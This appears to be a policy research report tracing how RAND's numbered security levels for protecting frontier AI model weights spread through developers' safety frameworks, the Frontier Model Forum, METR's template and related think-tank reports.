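| Amazon | No | No | No | None found |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No | None found |
| Cohere | No | No | No classes, though it mentions insiders | None found |
| Naver | No | No | No; METR finds no weight-security measures | None found |

Other frameworks may cite RAND even though no such citations were found. METR quotes selectively, and its extract from Anthropic's policy omits the item that cites RAND, so its extracts from the other frameworks could omit similar citations. Developers may also have revised their frameworks during 2026, or RAND's terms may appear in other documents. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate frameworks to meet their obligations under Californian and European rules.

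Unlike Google, Magic, which develops AI models for coding, credits RAND for its measures but doesn't use the levels. It will adopt the measures once it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous capabilities it tracks. METR quotes two of the measures: stronger protection for weights and code, and tighter internal access controls. Both are so general that any security standard would include them, so only the citation shows that they came from RAND.

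Microsoft doesn't cite RAND in the quoted passages, but its wording suggests that it borrowed from RAND, possibly in two places. For models that pose a high risk, Microsoft requires protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", as quoted by METR. This is very close to RAND's title for OC3, which has the same unusual pairing of criminals with insiders. For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft expects to need physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and RAND lists a hardware cap on outgoing data at SL4.

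Other phrases in Microsoft's framework match Google's first framework. Microsoft refers to "access control list hygiene" and to "high-trust developer environments", such as hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging. Google had used all of these terms in May 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI were the only other frontier companies with frameworks, so Microsoft's came later. Unless both companies drew on a common source, Microsoft's staff had very probably read Google's framework. They could have picked up RAND's ideas there too, except for the bandwidth limits, which Google doesn't mention. Because frameworks are public, developers can copy RAND's ideas from each other without any contact with RAND.

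G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, uses labels that are misleadingly similar to RAND's. Its levels run from "Security level 1" to "Security level 4" and rise with the strength of the attacker. But METR's extracts show that G42's level 3 is supposed to resist concerted attempts supported by state programmes, which RAND would put at SL4 or above. Its level 4 has almost the same description as its level 3, and even its level 2 is meant to make theft by state-sponsored groups highly unlikely. G42 therefore probably didn't start from RAND's definitions. It shares RAND's idea of matching protection to attackers, but "security level" is a common enough term that G42 could have chosen it independently.

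xAI mentions a single standard, security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor. It is a threshold rather than a scale, and too common a distinction to point to any source.

The other six do not specify classes of attacker in the quoted passages. OpenAI lists six areas of security practice for its High capability threshold, including access management and supply-chain security. Amazon describes its own cloud products in some detail, including the encryption standard for stored data. Meta limits access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts, with protection against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". NVIDIA restricts early access to essential personnel, and Cohere lists the controls that protect its systems generally. These developers may well use RAND's report internally. OpenAI's six areas, for instance, are compatible with almost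 any security standard, including RAND's.

### Timing and extent of the borrowing

Judging by the dates, Google and Anthropic could have taken the levels from RAND's published reports alone. Google's May 2024 comparison came before the final report but cites the interim one. Every SL number in the two companies' frameworks dates from at least eight months after the final report appeared on RAND's website, which is ample time for someone to read it and propose using it. Consultation, conferences or new staff may still have sped up the process. The latest version of each framework predates RAND's renaming of the levels in July 2026, so its use of the older labels doesn't indicate whether the company will adopt the new ones.

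The two companies' known contact with RAND also does little to explain the order in which they used the labels. Both had someone among RAND's named contributors, and Anthropic's was its security chief, yet Anthropic used its first SL number a year after Google had based its security recommendations on the scale. The difficulty of switching may explain more. Anthropic had tied its whole policy, including its rules for releasing models, to its ASL numbers, and it introduced SL4 in the same revision in which it stopped using ASLs to define future requirements. Google had not yet attached its CCLs to its own security levels, so it could easily drop those levels.

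Developers can take three things from RAND: the idea of ranking attackers, the security level labels and the benchmark measures. The idea of ranking attackers is the most widespread, but it is the hardest to trace to RAND because Anthropic, Microsoft and G42, which all use some version of it, could each have reached it independently. The labels are easy to trace, but few developers use them. The benchmark measures are the hardest to identify. Magic credits RAND for its measures, but they are too general to recognise as RAND's. Microsoft has more recognisable measures but doesn't credit RAND. Google uses the labels most but explicitly leaves out the measures, although developers' own staff helped to shape them.

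## The Frontier Model Forum's security work

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop shared safety and security practices. Anthropic and Google are the two developers known to use RAND's numbered levels, and the Forum could easily have carried RAND's terms from one developer to another. Its main publications on security and on safety frameworks do not name RAND, so if the Forum did spread the terms, it probably did so in private meetings. There is little evidence of what members discussed there.

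### Members and workstreams

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The list in the Forum's *Publications* runs to the end of July 2026 and contains no announcement of a later member. The Forum's executive director named the same six members to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented record on safety, and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Each member company has one seat on the board. None of the six board members has a job title in information security, and most work in policy or public affairs,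 so any detailed discussion of RAND's levels probably took place among the companies' technical staff.

Those staff contribute through four workstreams: biology, cyber (how models might help attackers or defenders), AI security (how developers protect their own models and systems) and frontier AI frameworks. RAND's report is most relevant to the last two. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Forum's comment to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says the Forum draws on the expertise of its members and outside scientists to develop best practices for the industry.

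According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream*, the security group brings cybersecurity professionals and AI researchers together in "focused workshops". The Forum doesn't give the workshops' dates, agendas or participants. It lists only three publications from the group: a brief on basic security practices (July 2024), one on using AI for cyber defence (November 2024) and one on adversarial distillation (February 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a rival copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights.

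The biology group seems to have been busier. In its annual report, the Forum describes bi-monthly meetings of biosafety experts and three briefs that came out of them. For cyber and security together, it reports two briefs, both from 2024, and no regular meetings. The Forum may not have publicized its security meetings, or it may have held few.

### What the Forum has published

The Forum doesn't mention RAND or its security levels in any of these nine documents:

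- Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* (July 2024): general security advice for AI developers.
- Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (November 2024): what a safety framework should contain.
- Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025): ways of deciding when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards.
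- Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): which risks the members' frameworks cover and how the members set their thresholds.
- Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025): safeguards in models and the systems around them, excluding organisational security.
- Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): testing by outsiders, with security discussed mainly as the testers' duty to protect what they are given.
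- The annual report for 2024 and 2025.
- Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): the use of models in cyberattacks, excluding protection of the models themselves.
- Meserole's testimony to Congress (June 2026).

Several of these omissions mean little. A report on testing models for dangerous abilities has no particular reason to discuss weight theft, and the Forum ruled that subject out of its reports on mitigations and cyber risk. The omissions from the security brief, the framework brief, the risk taxonomy and the testimony are more informative, because RAND's scale was relevant to their subjects.

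The Forum's security brief came out on 31 July 2024, two months after RAND's final report. The Forum recommends many measures that RAND also lists, including encrypted weights, multifactor authentication, a programme against insider threats and a rule that critical tasks require at least two administrators. RAND spreads such measures over several levels, but the Forum doesn't rank the measures or the attackers they should stop.

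The features that would point to RAND are also missing. The Forum asks for "multiple layers" of security without specifying how many, and it doesn't group insiders with crime syndicates. The Forum also names its own sources. It drew its recommendations loosely from "Secure by Design", an approach in which developers build security into software from the beginning, and referred firms to established standards:

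- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and its guides to secure software development
- SLSA, a set of levels for protecting software supply chains
- the CIS Critical Security Controls, a list of baseline protections
- ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which companies use to demonstrate sound security management

The Forum's recommendations do not include NIST SP 800-171 or FedRAMP's "High" requirements, both of which RAND builds into its benchmarks. The measures that both organisations recommend are common in ordinary cybersecurity, so the Forum's security experts did not need RAND's report to think of them.

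In the November 2024 brief on frameworks, the Forum advises developers to describe the measures they will apply at each threshold, for example to prevent the theft of a dangerous model. It doesn't suggest a scale for those measures, but it links to the frameworks of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic, and to METR's comparison of such frameworks. Google and Anthropic had both cited RAND by then, so a reader who followed the links could have found RAND's report, though anyone could already read the developers' frameworks on their websites.

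The Forum's most surprising failure to credit RAND is in its risk taxonomy of June 2025. There the Forum explains when Google might depart from its own security recommendations, and notes that Google may adjust "security levels" for a model no more capable than others already widely available. Google had begun to state those recommendations in RAND's levels four months earlier, in version 2.0 of its framework, but the Forum does not mention where the levels came from. In the same report, it traces the history of safety frameworks, crediting Anthropic, OpenAI and METR for the first ones and citing precedents in nuclear energy, finance and national security. It may have left RAND out because it was writing more about when developers should act than about how they should protect weights.

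The Forum shares RAND's idea of matching defences to attackers. In its mitigations report, it lists developing infrastructure security "proportional to threat actors' or models' capabilities" as an area for further work. In its cyber report of February 2026, it describes much the same idea as a "critical need". RAND had published a scale for this purpose in May 2024. The Forum may reasonably have thought that the scale left the problem unsolved, since RAND called its own benchmarks incomplete, but it didn't present the scale even as a starting point.

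In the cyber report, the Forum also gives advice on describing attackers, ranging from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, a standard term for skilled, patient attackers who are often backed by states. It recommends general tools such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and STRIDE, a way of sorting threats by type. It does not recommend RAND's five classes of operation, which include budgets and team sizes and would have been useful here.

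Meserole told Congress that "the novelty of frontier AI capabilities does not demand novel security practices". The testimony cites the 2024 security brief and lists familiar controls such as layered defences, access controls and continuous monitoring. Such controls make up most of RAND's lower levels, so the testimony fits those levels better than SL5. Meserole also devoted a section to adversarial distillation, where a scale for weight security is of limited use.

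The Forum may cite RAND in other papers, though most of these are about different subjects. Its June 2026 brief on AI agents covers the security of the models, the software built around them and the tools they can use, and draws on discussions with security experts inside and outside the Forum. A May 2026 brief covers reporting and responding to incidents. An April 2025 technical report covers tests of what models can do, but not tests of safeguards. Even if one of the 2026 briefs cites RAND, it came too late to explain how Google and Anthropic learned of the levels.

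### Workshops and the information-sharing agreement

Much of the Forum's work is private, so its members may have discussed RAND even though its publications don't mention it. The Forum based its 2024 security brief partly on talks with its members' security experts. Those talks must have taken place by July 2024, around the time RAND finished its report, and staff at some member companies had already helped RAND with it. The Forum doesn't name the experts it consulted, but if they included Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, or another of RAND's contributors, they could have described RAND's levels to colleagues at other companies.

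The Forum may also have left RAND out because it meant its security series to record "consensus approaches", an aim that favours practices all its members accept. In July 2024, Google was the only member known to have used RAND's levels in a framework, and only for comparison with its own. The Forum would probably have left the levels out of a consensus document even if the experts had discussed them at length.

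Secrecy is a less convincing explanation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review all of that group's material before publication, because details about cyber threats could help attackers. But RAND's report has been public since May 2024, so citing it would reveal nothing new.

RAND asked Forum attendees to comment on a draft of its 2026 study, so some of them probably know RAND's later work. But by then Google had already cited RAND's first scale.

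Outside experts could also have brought RAND's terms to the Frontier Model Forum. *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes the Forum working with researchers, policymakers and organisations that have experience with safety frameworks. The annual report gives one example, an event on harmonising frameworks at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The Forum's account of the event covers the components and design of frameworks but doesn't mention the security of model weights.

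Microsoft's framework is perhaps the best place to look for signs of private exchange, because it echoes both RAND's report and Google's first framework. Microsoft's staff more likely took shared phrases such as "high-trust developer environments" from Google's published framework than from discussions at the Forum, although the two companies are both founding members and their security staff could have worked out the phrases together there. The phrases don't appear in the Forum's security brief, where common language would be expected, and people who copy from a document are more likely to reproduce its exact words than people who remember a conversation.

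The Forum's other private channel is an agreement on sharing information, which its members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

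The second category is relevant to weight theft because members may tell each other about possible attackers and their methods. They could use RAND's classes to describe how capable those attackers are, but there is no public evidence that they do.

In February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols might include security measures, but the Forum doesn't describe them. The only products it mentions are guidance on how models should respond to requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and related test data, neither of which involves protecting weights.

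The agreement was also signed too late to explain most of the known borrowing. By March 2025, Google had already adopted RAND's scale and Anthropic had cited the report. The two later changes were Anthropic's first use of SL4, in February 2026, and Google's "Security Level 2+", in April 2026. Members could have discussed either change under the agreement, but both companies already knew RAND's report and could have made the changes without help. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier AI companies that aren't members, which would make membership a less reliable sign of who has access to the shared information.

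### Members compared with non-members

If the Forum had spread RAND's terms effectively, its members should use them much more often than other developers do. METR's list of twelve developers with published frameworks includes all six members and six non-members (Magic, G42, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver). The table compares what is known about their frameworks.

| Feature of the framework | Members (of six) | Non-members (of six) |
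|---|---|---|
| Names RAND on weight security | 2: Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 1: Magic |
| Uses RAND's numbered levels | 2: Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 0 |
| Describes attackers in its own words | 3: Anthropic, Google DeepMind (partly), Microsoft | 3: G42, Magic, xAI |
| Sets capability thresholds | 6 | 3: G42, Magic, xAI |

Two Forum members and one non-member, Magic, name RAND, which is not a meaningful difference between the groups. Magic learned of RAND's recommendations without being a member, perhaps by reading the report or hearing about it from someone who had. Describing attackers is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't depend on membership either.

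Only Forum members use RAND's numbered levels, and of the six members, only Google and Anthropic are known to. The other four include two of the Forum's founders, so membership alone was not enough to make a company adopt the levels. Google and Anthropic also each have someone among the named contributors to RAND's report. With so few companies, we can't separate the effect of contributing to the report from the effect of belonging to the Forum.

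Amazon and Meta offer a further test of whether the Forum spread RAND's scale, because both joined after the Forum was founded and before they published their frameworks. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, more than eight months after joining. Amazon had published one by June 2025, when the Forum listed a framework for every member. Neither company is known to name RAND or describe classes of attacker in its framework. If the Forum's meetings were passing on RAND's scale, the two companies apparently saw no reason to use it in public.

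The pattern is different for capability thresholds, the subject of much of the Forum's published work. METR finds them in the frameworks of all six members but only three of the six non-members. The Forum's influence can't explain all of this difference. Some members had thresholds before it published any advice on them, the voluntary commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 also call for them, and the Forum admits only companies with a documented safety record. Still, one would expect a difference of this size if the Forum had spread an idea, and there is no such difference for citations of RAND.

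In version 2.0 of its framework, Google credits the Forum on how to structure a framework and separately cites RAND on security. These citations alone don't show how Google first heard of RAND, but Google had already cited RAND's interim report on 17 May 2024, when the Forum's only published briefs were about red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and measuring the computing power used to train models.

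## Think-tank and evaluator reports that repeat RAND's terms

Several reports by evaluators and think tanks have repeated RAND's terms since August 2024, but developers probably learned little about the scale from them. Three months before METR published its first comparison of developers' policies, Google had already compared its security levels with RAND's. Google had adopted RAND's scale by February 2025, before METR and the Institute for Progress set RAND's levels as targets. The reports probably had more effect on how people outside the companies talk about security. They presented SL3 and SL5 as targets, which makes it easier to criticise a developer for aiming low.

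The first writers to repeat a label cite its source and explain it. Later writers copy the label from them and shorten or omit the explanation. Eventually people write "SL3" without having opened RAND's report, and may mean something slightly different by it. Each use also makes the label a safer choice for the next writer, who can expect readers to recognise it. By 2026 a developer choosing a security scale had that reason to prefer RAND's, even if no single document had persuaded anyone there. This kind of influence is nearly impossible to trace, but it is easier to check whether a particular report came early enough, and used RAND's labels clearly enough, to explain a particular framework.

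### METR's comparison of frameworks

METR was well placed to spread RAND's terms. METR says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum linked to METR's comparison of such policies. METR published the first edition of the comparison in August 2024, when only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. It published later editions in November 2024, March 2025 and December 2025.

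In the August edition, METR wrote that outside attackers range "from opportunistic actors to top-priority nation-state operations", and cited RAND's report in a footnote. "Top-priority" is RAND's word for OC5 operations. "Opportunistic" matches OC2, but Anthropic had also used it in its 2023 policy, which METR quotes in the same section. METR therefore took RAND's idea of ranking attackers, and some of its wording, without the OC or SL numbers. It kept the sentence unchanged in the November 2024 and December 2025 editions.

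METR also cut RAND's labels from the policies it quoted. Google's first framework gave RAND equivalents for four of its five security levels. METR's extract lists all five levels with shortened descriptions and omits the equivalents. The November edition repeated that extract and added one from Anthropic's new policy, without the list of guidance in which Anthropic names RAND. METR presumably made these cuts for length, but readers of either 2024 edition would have found RAND's work on weight security only in METR's footnotes, and would not have learned that Google or Anthropic had cited it.

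By December 2025, the extracts in METR's comparison named RAND. METR quoted Google's statement that its security levels follow RAND's framework, and Magic's statement that its measures come from RAND's recommendations. METR's own introduction to the subject still had no SL numbers, so in this comparison METR was reporting RAND's terms after developers had already used them. Magic's policy dates from August 2024 or earlier, because METR listed it in a footnote that month, but Magic may have added the passage about RAND later.

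A developer could still have found RAND's report through METR's footnotes, but Anthropic evidently got its link somewhere else. Its link carries a tag from RAND's own Twitter thread, whereas METR linked to the plain address on RAND's website. Anthropic was the obvious developer to check because it first cited the report in October 2024, less than two months after METR's first edition.

Microsoft's framework shares several phrases with Google's first one. Microsoft's staff could have found two of them, "Access Control List hygiene" and "High-trust developer environments", in the 2024 editions of METR's comparison. Those editions omit Google's description of the environments, with hardened, tamper-resistant workstations and enhanced logging, but Microsoft's framework repeats it. Microsoft's staff must therefore have seen a fuller text than METR's extract, most likely Google's framework itself.

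### METR's sample framework

METR used RAND's labels much more freely in a template for developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, whose first version dates from April 2025. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer and left placeholders for the details. METR also waived its copyright and offered the text in English, French and Chinese, so a company could copy whole paragraphs.

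The imaginary developer promises to meet at least "the RAND SL3 security goal", to guard against insiders, including its own AI systems, and to pursue SL4 or SL5 where appropriate. It will move to at least SL4 when it can reasonably foresee threats from OC4 attackers. RAND intended the scale to work this way, with the expected attacker determining the level.

METR then attached levels to particular capabilities, as Google had done two months earlier. The thresholds differ in detail, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

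| Capability | Google's framework, February 2025 | METR's template, April 2025 | METR's template, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Serious cyberattacks | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | SL3 | SL4 or higher | SL3 or higher |

In April METR asked for one level more than Google did in every row. Google kept its levels the same in its next version, which came out that September, so METR's template probably had not persuaded it.

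METR's template uses SL3 partly because METR drew mainly on the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses RAND's SL3. METR said that the template did not represent its view of an ideal framework. It paired the levels with capabilities itself, and noted that the code doesn't prescribe this pairing. METR was thus passing on a label that European officials had already adopted, and showing developers how to use it.

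METR revised the template in August 2025 to follow the final code, and lowered the security level for AI research without giving a reason. It also redefined the threshold, which a model could now reach by succeeding half the time at machine-learning projects that take human experts at least eight hours. SL4 may have looked unrealistic as a condition for developing such a model. In both versions, METR warned that the measures for SL4 and above did not exist yet, although RAND had outlined them.

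The meaning of SL3 also shifted as METR repeated the term. In April METR explained SL3 as protection against "well-resourced, motivated non-state adversaries" and listed insiders separately. RAND's SL3 already includes insiders, so a reader who learned the term from METR could think a company might reach SL3 without defending against its own staff. By August METR was explaining SL3 as protection against theft by "most malicious attackers", which is even vaguer. METR also switched between an SL3 "goal" and SL3 "standards", although RAND had said its levels were not meant as a standard.

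In the August version, METR wrote that the developer would design its security to meet the template's objectives or "industry best practices, like RAND's SL3 and RAND's SL4". A level can hardly be an industry best practice if nobody has finished developing its measures. METR may have meant only that RAND's report is a respected source of advice.

But the phrase could have legal consequences. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, as METR noted when it revised the template again in November 2025. If enough documents call SL3 a best practice, a developer may find it easier to adopt SL3 than to explain why it hasn't. The case for consensus is stronger at SL1 and SL2, where RAND's experts largely agreed, than at SL4, where they did not.

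In the November version, METR also tightened some of its requirements. It added a second threshold for cyberattacks, which requires SL4 once a model has a 50% chance of solving problems that take a typical human expert 40 hours. For chemical and biological weapons, it now required independent assurance that the developer had met SL3, whereas earlier versions let the developer judge for itself. METR also distanced itself further from the text, writing that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels or represented what METR would recommend if regulation didn't require it.

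There is little sign that developers copied any of this. METR's December 2025 comparison came eight months after the first template, and none of the twelve frameworks in it uses the words "RAND SL3" in the passages on weight security. Google's table has a "Security level 3", but Google had been using RAND's third level since February, before the first template.

Anthropic is the only developer known to have started using RAND's numbers after the template appeared. It recommended SL4 to the industry in February 2026. METR may have influenced that recommendation, since it had asked for SL4 or higher for automated AI research in April 2025. But Google had recommended SL4 for a similar capability before METR did, and Anthropic had written in October 2024 that it expected automated research to require protection against theft by states, especially if the research sped up dramatically. At most,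 then, METR or Google gave Anthropic a name for a requirement it already had.

### A national effort toward SL5

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, set a much higher target in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where he proposed that the US government lead a two- to three-year effort to make SL5 achievable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published the essay in 2025 in a collection of proposals for using AI in science and security.

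Nevo argued that companies will not reach this level alone. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its models. An enemy state might plant a hidden flaw for use in wartime, which would not harm the company in peacetime. Companies are also racing each other, so one that spends heavily on security falls behind those that don't. Google and Anthropic make a similar point in their frameworks, which recommend SL4 for the whole industry but don't promise that either company will meet it alone.

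The proposal is largely a list of jobs for American agencies:

- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- Other agencies would help AI companies to screen staff and to check where their hardware comes from.
- The National Security Agency, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy.
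- The Defense or Energy Department would build small, highly secure data centres that can run models but not train them, followed by full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo wanted the tools for SL5 to be ready in case the country came to need them, but did not ask developers to adopt SL5 immediately. Nevo also left open whether the government should require companies to use the tools if that need arose. The essay is therefore an unlikely source for a company's framework, because a developer could agree with all of it and have nothing to add to its own policy until the government acted.

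SL5 also covers more in the essay than it did in RAND's report. Nevo, the scale's lead author, applied the level to whole AI systems rather than weights alone, and to sabotage and tampering as well as theft. Nevo also described it as security "even from the most capable nation states", without RAND's more cautious wording.

Nevo also uses the essay to criticise developers' frameworks. Google had assigned SL2 to models that could help to cause mass casualties, and Nevo pointed out that SL2 protects against professional opportunists but not against crime syndicates or insiders. This criticism was easy to make because anyone could look up which attackers SL2 leaves out. OpenAI had named no level, so Nevo could object only that it made no commitment to concrete measures or benchmarks. That objection is a little harsh, since OpenAI lists six areas of security practice that it will require for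 such models, but the list is too general to compare with RAND's scale. Using RAND's labels thus exposes a company to more precise criticism, which may be one reason why so few companies use them.

The "Security Level 2+" that Google introduced in April 2026 adds protection against roughly the two groups that Nevo had said SL2 leaves out. This is the best candidate for one of these reports having changed a framework. But METR's template had also asked for protection against both groups, in wording closer to Google's, and so had the European code that METR was following. A large company has more reason to satisfy a regulator than to respond to an essay. Google could also have noticed the gap itself, since it had been using RAND's attacker classes since September 2025.

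No known framework cites Nevo's essay, but its target of SL5 found support elsewhere. A cross-industry group, the SL5 Task Force, formed in the same year to work out how developers could reach that level. Other bodies have repeated RAND's terms without setting a target. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses RAND's title for OC3 without explaining that it belongs to a scale.

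### RAND's later reports

RAND has also repeated its own terms. In their 2025 study of how to govern AI security, Mitch and colleagues focused mainly on what would make companies follow any set of security rules. They examined seven American schemes that enforce security in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that such a scheme needs four elements: a capable body to lead it, a set of requirements, a way to check compliance, and a way to enforce it.

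RAND's scale can only set requirements. When a developer writes "SL3" in its framework, nobody is responsible for checking the claim or penalising the company if it is false. In November 2025, METR asked for independent assurance, which would provide some of that checking, but only at companies that chose to adopt it.

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of governing developers' security:

| Approach | How it would work | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance |
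|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law binds all developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers meet security rules in order to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | A consortium certifies companies that volunteer | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and may cooperate with government | Low | Low |

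The way developers now use RAND's labels belongs in the last row, because they decide whether to use the scale, which level to choose and whether they have reached it.

Mitch and colleagues summarize the requirements under these options mostly in the government's own terms. The federal standards would draw on work by NIST, the US standards agency, and include goals for protection against states. The scheme for federal suppliers would extend FedRAMP and have High, Medium and Low tiers. A regulator would probably find these terms easier to use than RAND's, because agencies and auditors already work with them. If the government adopted one of the schemes, developers might have to translate their SL numbers into its terms.

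RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models, extends the numbering further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and listed 44 ways of stealing know-how, compared with 38 for weights. They wanted to protect know-how because it is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers. An employee can give away an important technique in a conversation or a conference talk.

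The new levels build on the old ones, so a company must first protect its weights to a suitable level and then add measures for its know-how. The two levels can differ, so a company that thought its weights were the more likely target might aim for WSL4 on weights and only ISL2 on know-how. Giving two levels is more precise than the single "SL4" in Google's and Anthropic's frameworks, but harder to show in one column of a table.

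The report came out in July 2026, after the latest known version of either framework, so it can't have shaped them. It is mainly useful here as evidence of what developers do anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at the lower levels closely match good industry practice, which most leading developers might already follow. They described ISL1 and ISL2 as "security hygiene". ISL3 requires more, including an insider-threat programme and formal rules for classifying data, but they thought an ordinary company could probably manage it. The measures change how a company works only at ISL4 and ISL5, which include shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

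This is another reason to give little weight to matching measures at RAND's lower levels. It also suggests that these levels were easy to accept because a company could claim one without changing much.

Developers were clearly ahead of RAND on compartmentalisation, the practice of giving each person only the information they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made it the central principle for protecting know-how in their RAND report, but two developers had included it in their policies more than two years earlier. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for "internal compartmentalization for training techniques" at its ASL-3 level. OpenAI's December 2023 framework listed compartmentalisation as a possible step for dangerous models, along with tighter access to "algorithmic secrets". RAND may have picked up the idea from developers, or both may have taken it from intelligence agencies, which have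 long worked this way.

### Why RAND's numbers travelled further than other vocabularies

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another American think tank, offered alternatives to RAND's vocabulary in a paper on adapting cybersecurity frameworks to advanced AI. It proposed three ways to organise a developer's defences. The first sorts them by function, as NIST does in its frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk, the second sorts them by stage in a model's life, from design to use, and the third starts from attackers' known techniques, as in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The Institute also named the Frontier Model Forum as a body that could help put such ideas into practice.

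Developers use some of these vocabularies, though the paper probably had little influence on that. The Forum referred companies to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in July 2024 and recommended ATT&CK in February 2026. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 gives ATT&CK as an example of good practice for identifying threats to the company's weights. Microsoft promises several layers of defence "across the lifecycle". NIST and MITRE wrote their frameworks for organisations of every kind, and any experienced security team would know them.

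RAND's numbered levels have an advantage when a developer's safety framework has to state how much more protection a model needs once it becomes dangerous, because this requires a scale from weaker to stronger. NIST's functions don't provide one, since a company has to detect and respond to attacks whether it faces amateurs or spies. Stages of development show when to apply a measure, and ATT&CK describes what attackers do, but neither shows when a company has done enough. FedRAMP has ordered tiers, but they are based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would cause, not on which attackers should fail.

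A numbered level is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to publish its defences. Google could recommend SL2 or SL4 without listing the measures, which it expected to change. Using NIST's or MITRE's vocabulary would have committed it to more detail, because those terms describe particular activities or techniques.

These advantages explain why a developer would want numbered levels, but not why it would choose RAND's. G42 wrote its own four levels, and Google had its own five before it gave them up. A shared scale also allows comparison between companies, which depends on other people using it too. METR and Nevo made RAND's levels more useful for such comparisons by repeating them, even if neither was the first to show them to a developer.

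RAND's scale has also not replaced the older vocabularies. Anthropic named ATT&CK in its policy sixteen months before it used an SL number. It used ATT&CK to work out how attackers might reach its own weights, and SL4 to recommend how well the whole industry should protect the most dangerous models.

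## People who moved between RAND, security firms and AI developers

People hired to write a developer's policies bring the vocabulary they already have, whereas a developer can read METR's template or Nevo's essay without adopting RAND's terms. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky, who had helped with RAND's report, led the revision that first added SL4 to the company's policy. This is the closest match between a career move and a developer's use of the scale, but it is unknown who chose the term.

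### How a person brings terms into a company

People who draft a policy choose its words, subject to changes by colleagues and lawyers. The influence of those who write the company's threat model, its internal account of who might attack it and how, is less visible. If they sort attackers into RAND's five classes, the security team will plan in those classes, and the published framework may then contain RAND's categories without any mention of RAND. An outside contractor can have a similar effect, because staff who receive a report about SL4 have to learn what SL4 means, though they needn't use the term themselves.

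A new employee may also know RAND's scale well and never have a reason to mention it. The date of a move is therefore useful only to a reader who also knows when the developer first used RAND's terms and whether the new employee worked on the text that contains them.

### The report's six authors

When the report came out, five of its authors worked at RAND and the sixth, Dan Lahav, at the security firm Pattern Labs. There is no public record of any of the six later taking a job at an AI developer.

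Sella Nevo, the lead author, had moved in the opposite direction, from Google to RAND. At Google, Nevo led a team that used machine learning for humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting. Nevo left before Google first compared its security levels with RAND's in May 2024, and in July 2026 was still at RAND as director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Former colleagues at Google may have had an extra reason to notice the report, though flood forecasting has little to do with protecting model weights.

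RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo, credits Nevo's work on weights in its introduction with setting "a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs". RAND is praising its own director and doesn't name the labs. Only two developers are known to use the levels in their frameworks, so the claim, if accurate, is probably about internal practice. Nevo also said that RAND had given frontier AI labs recommendations for data centres that could withstand the most capable states. This advice concerns SL5, but Nevo gave no date for it, and neither Google nor Anthropic recommends SL5 in its framework.

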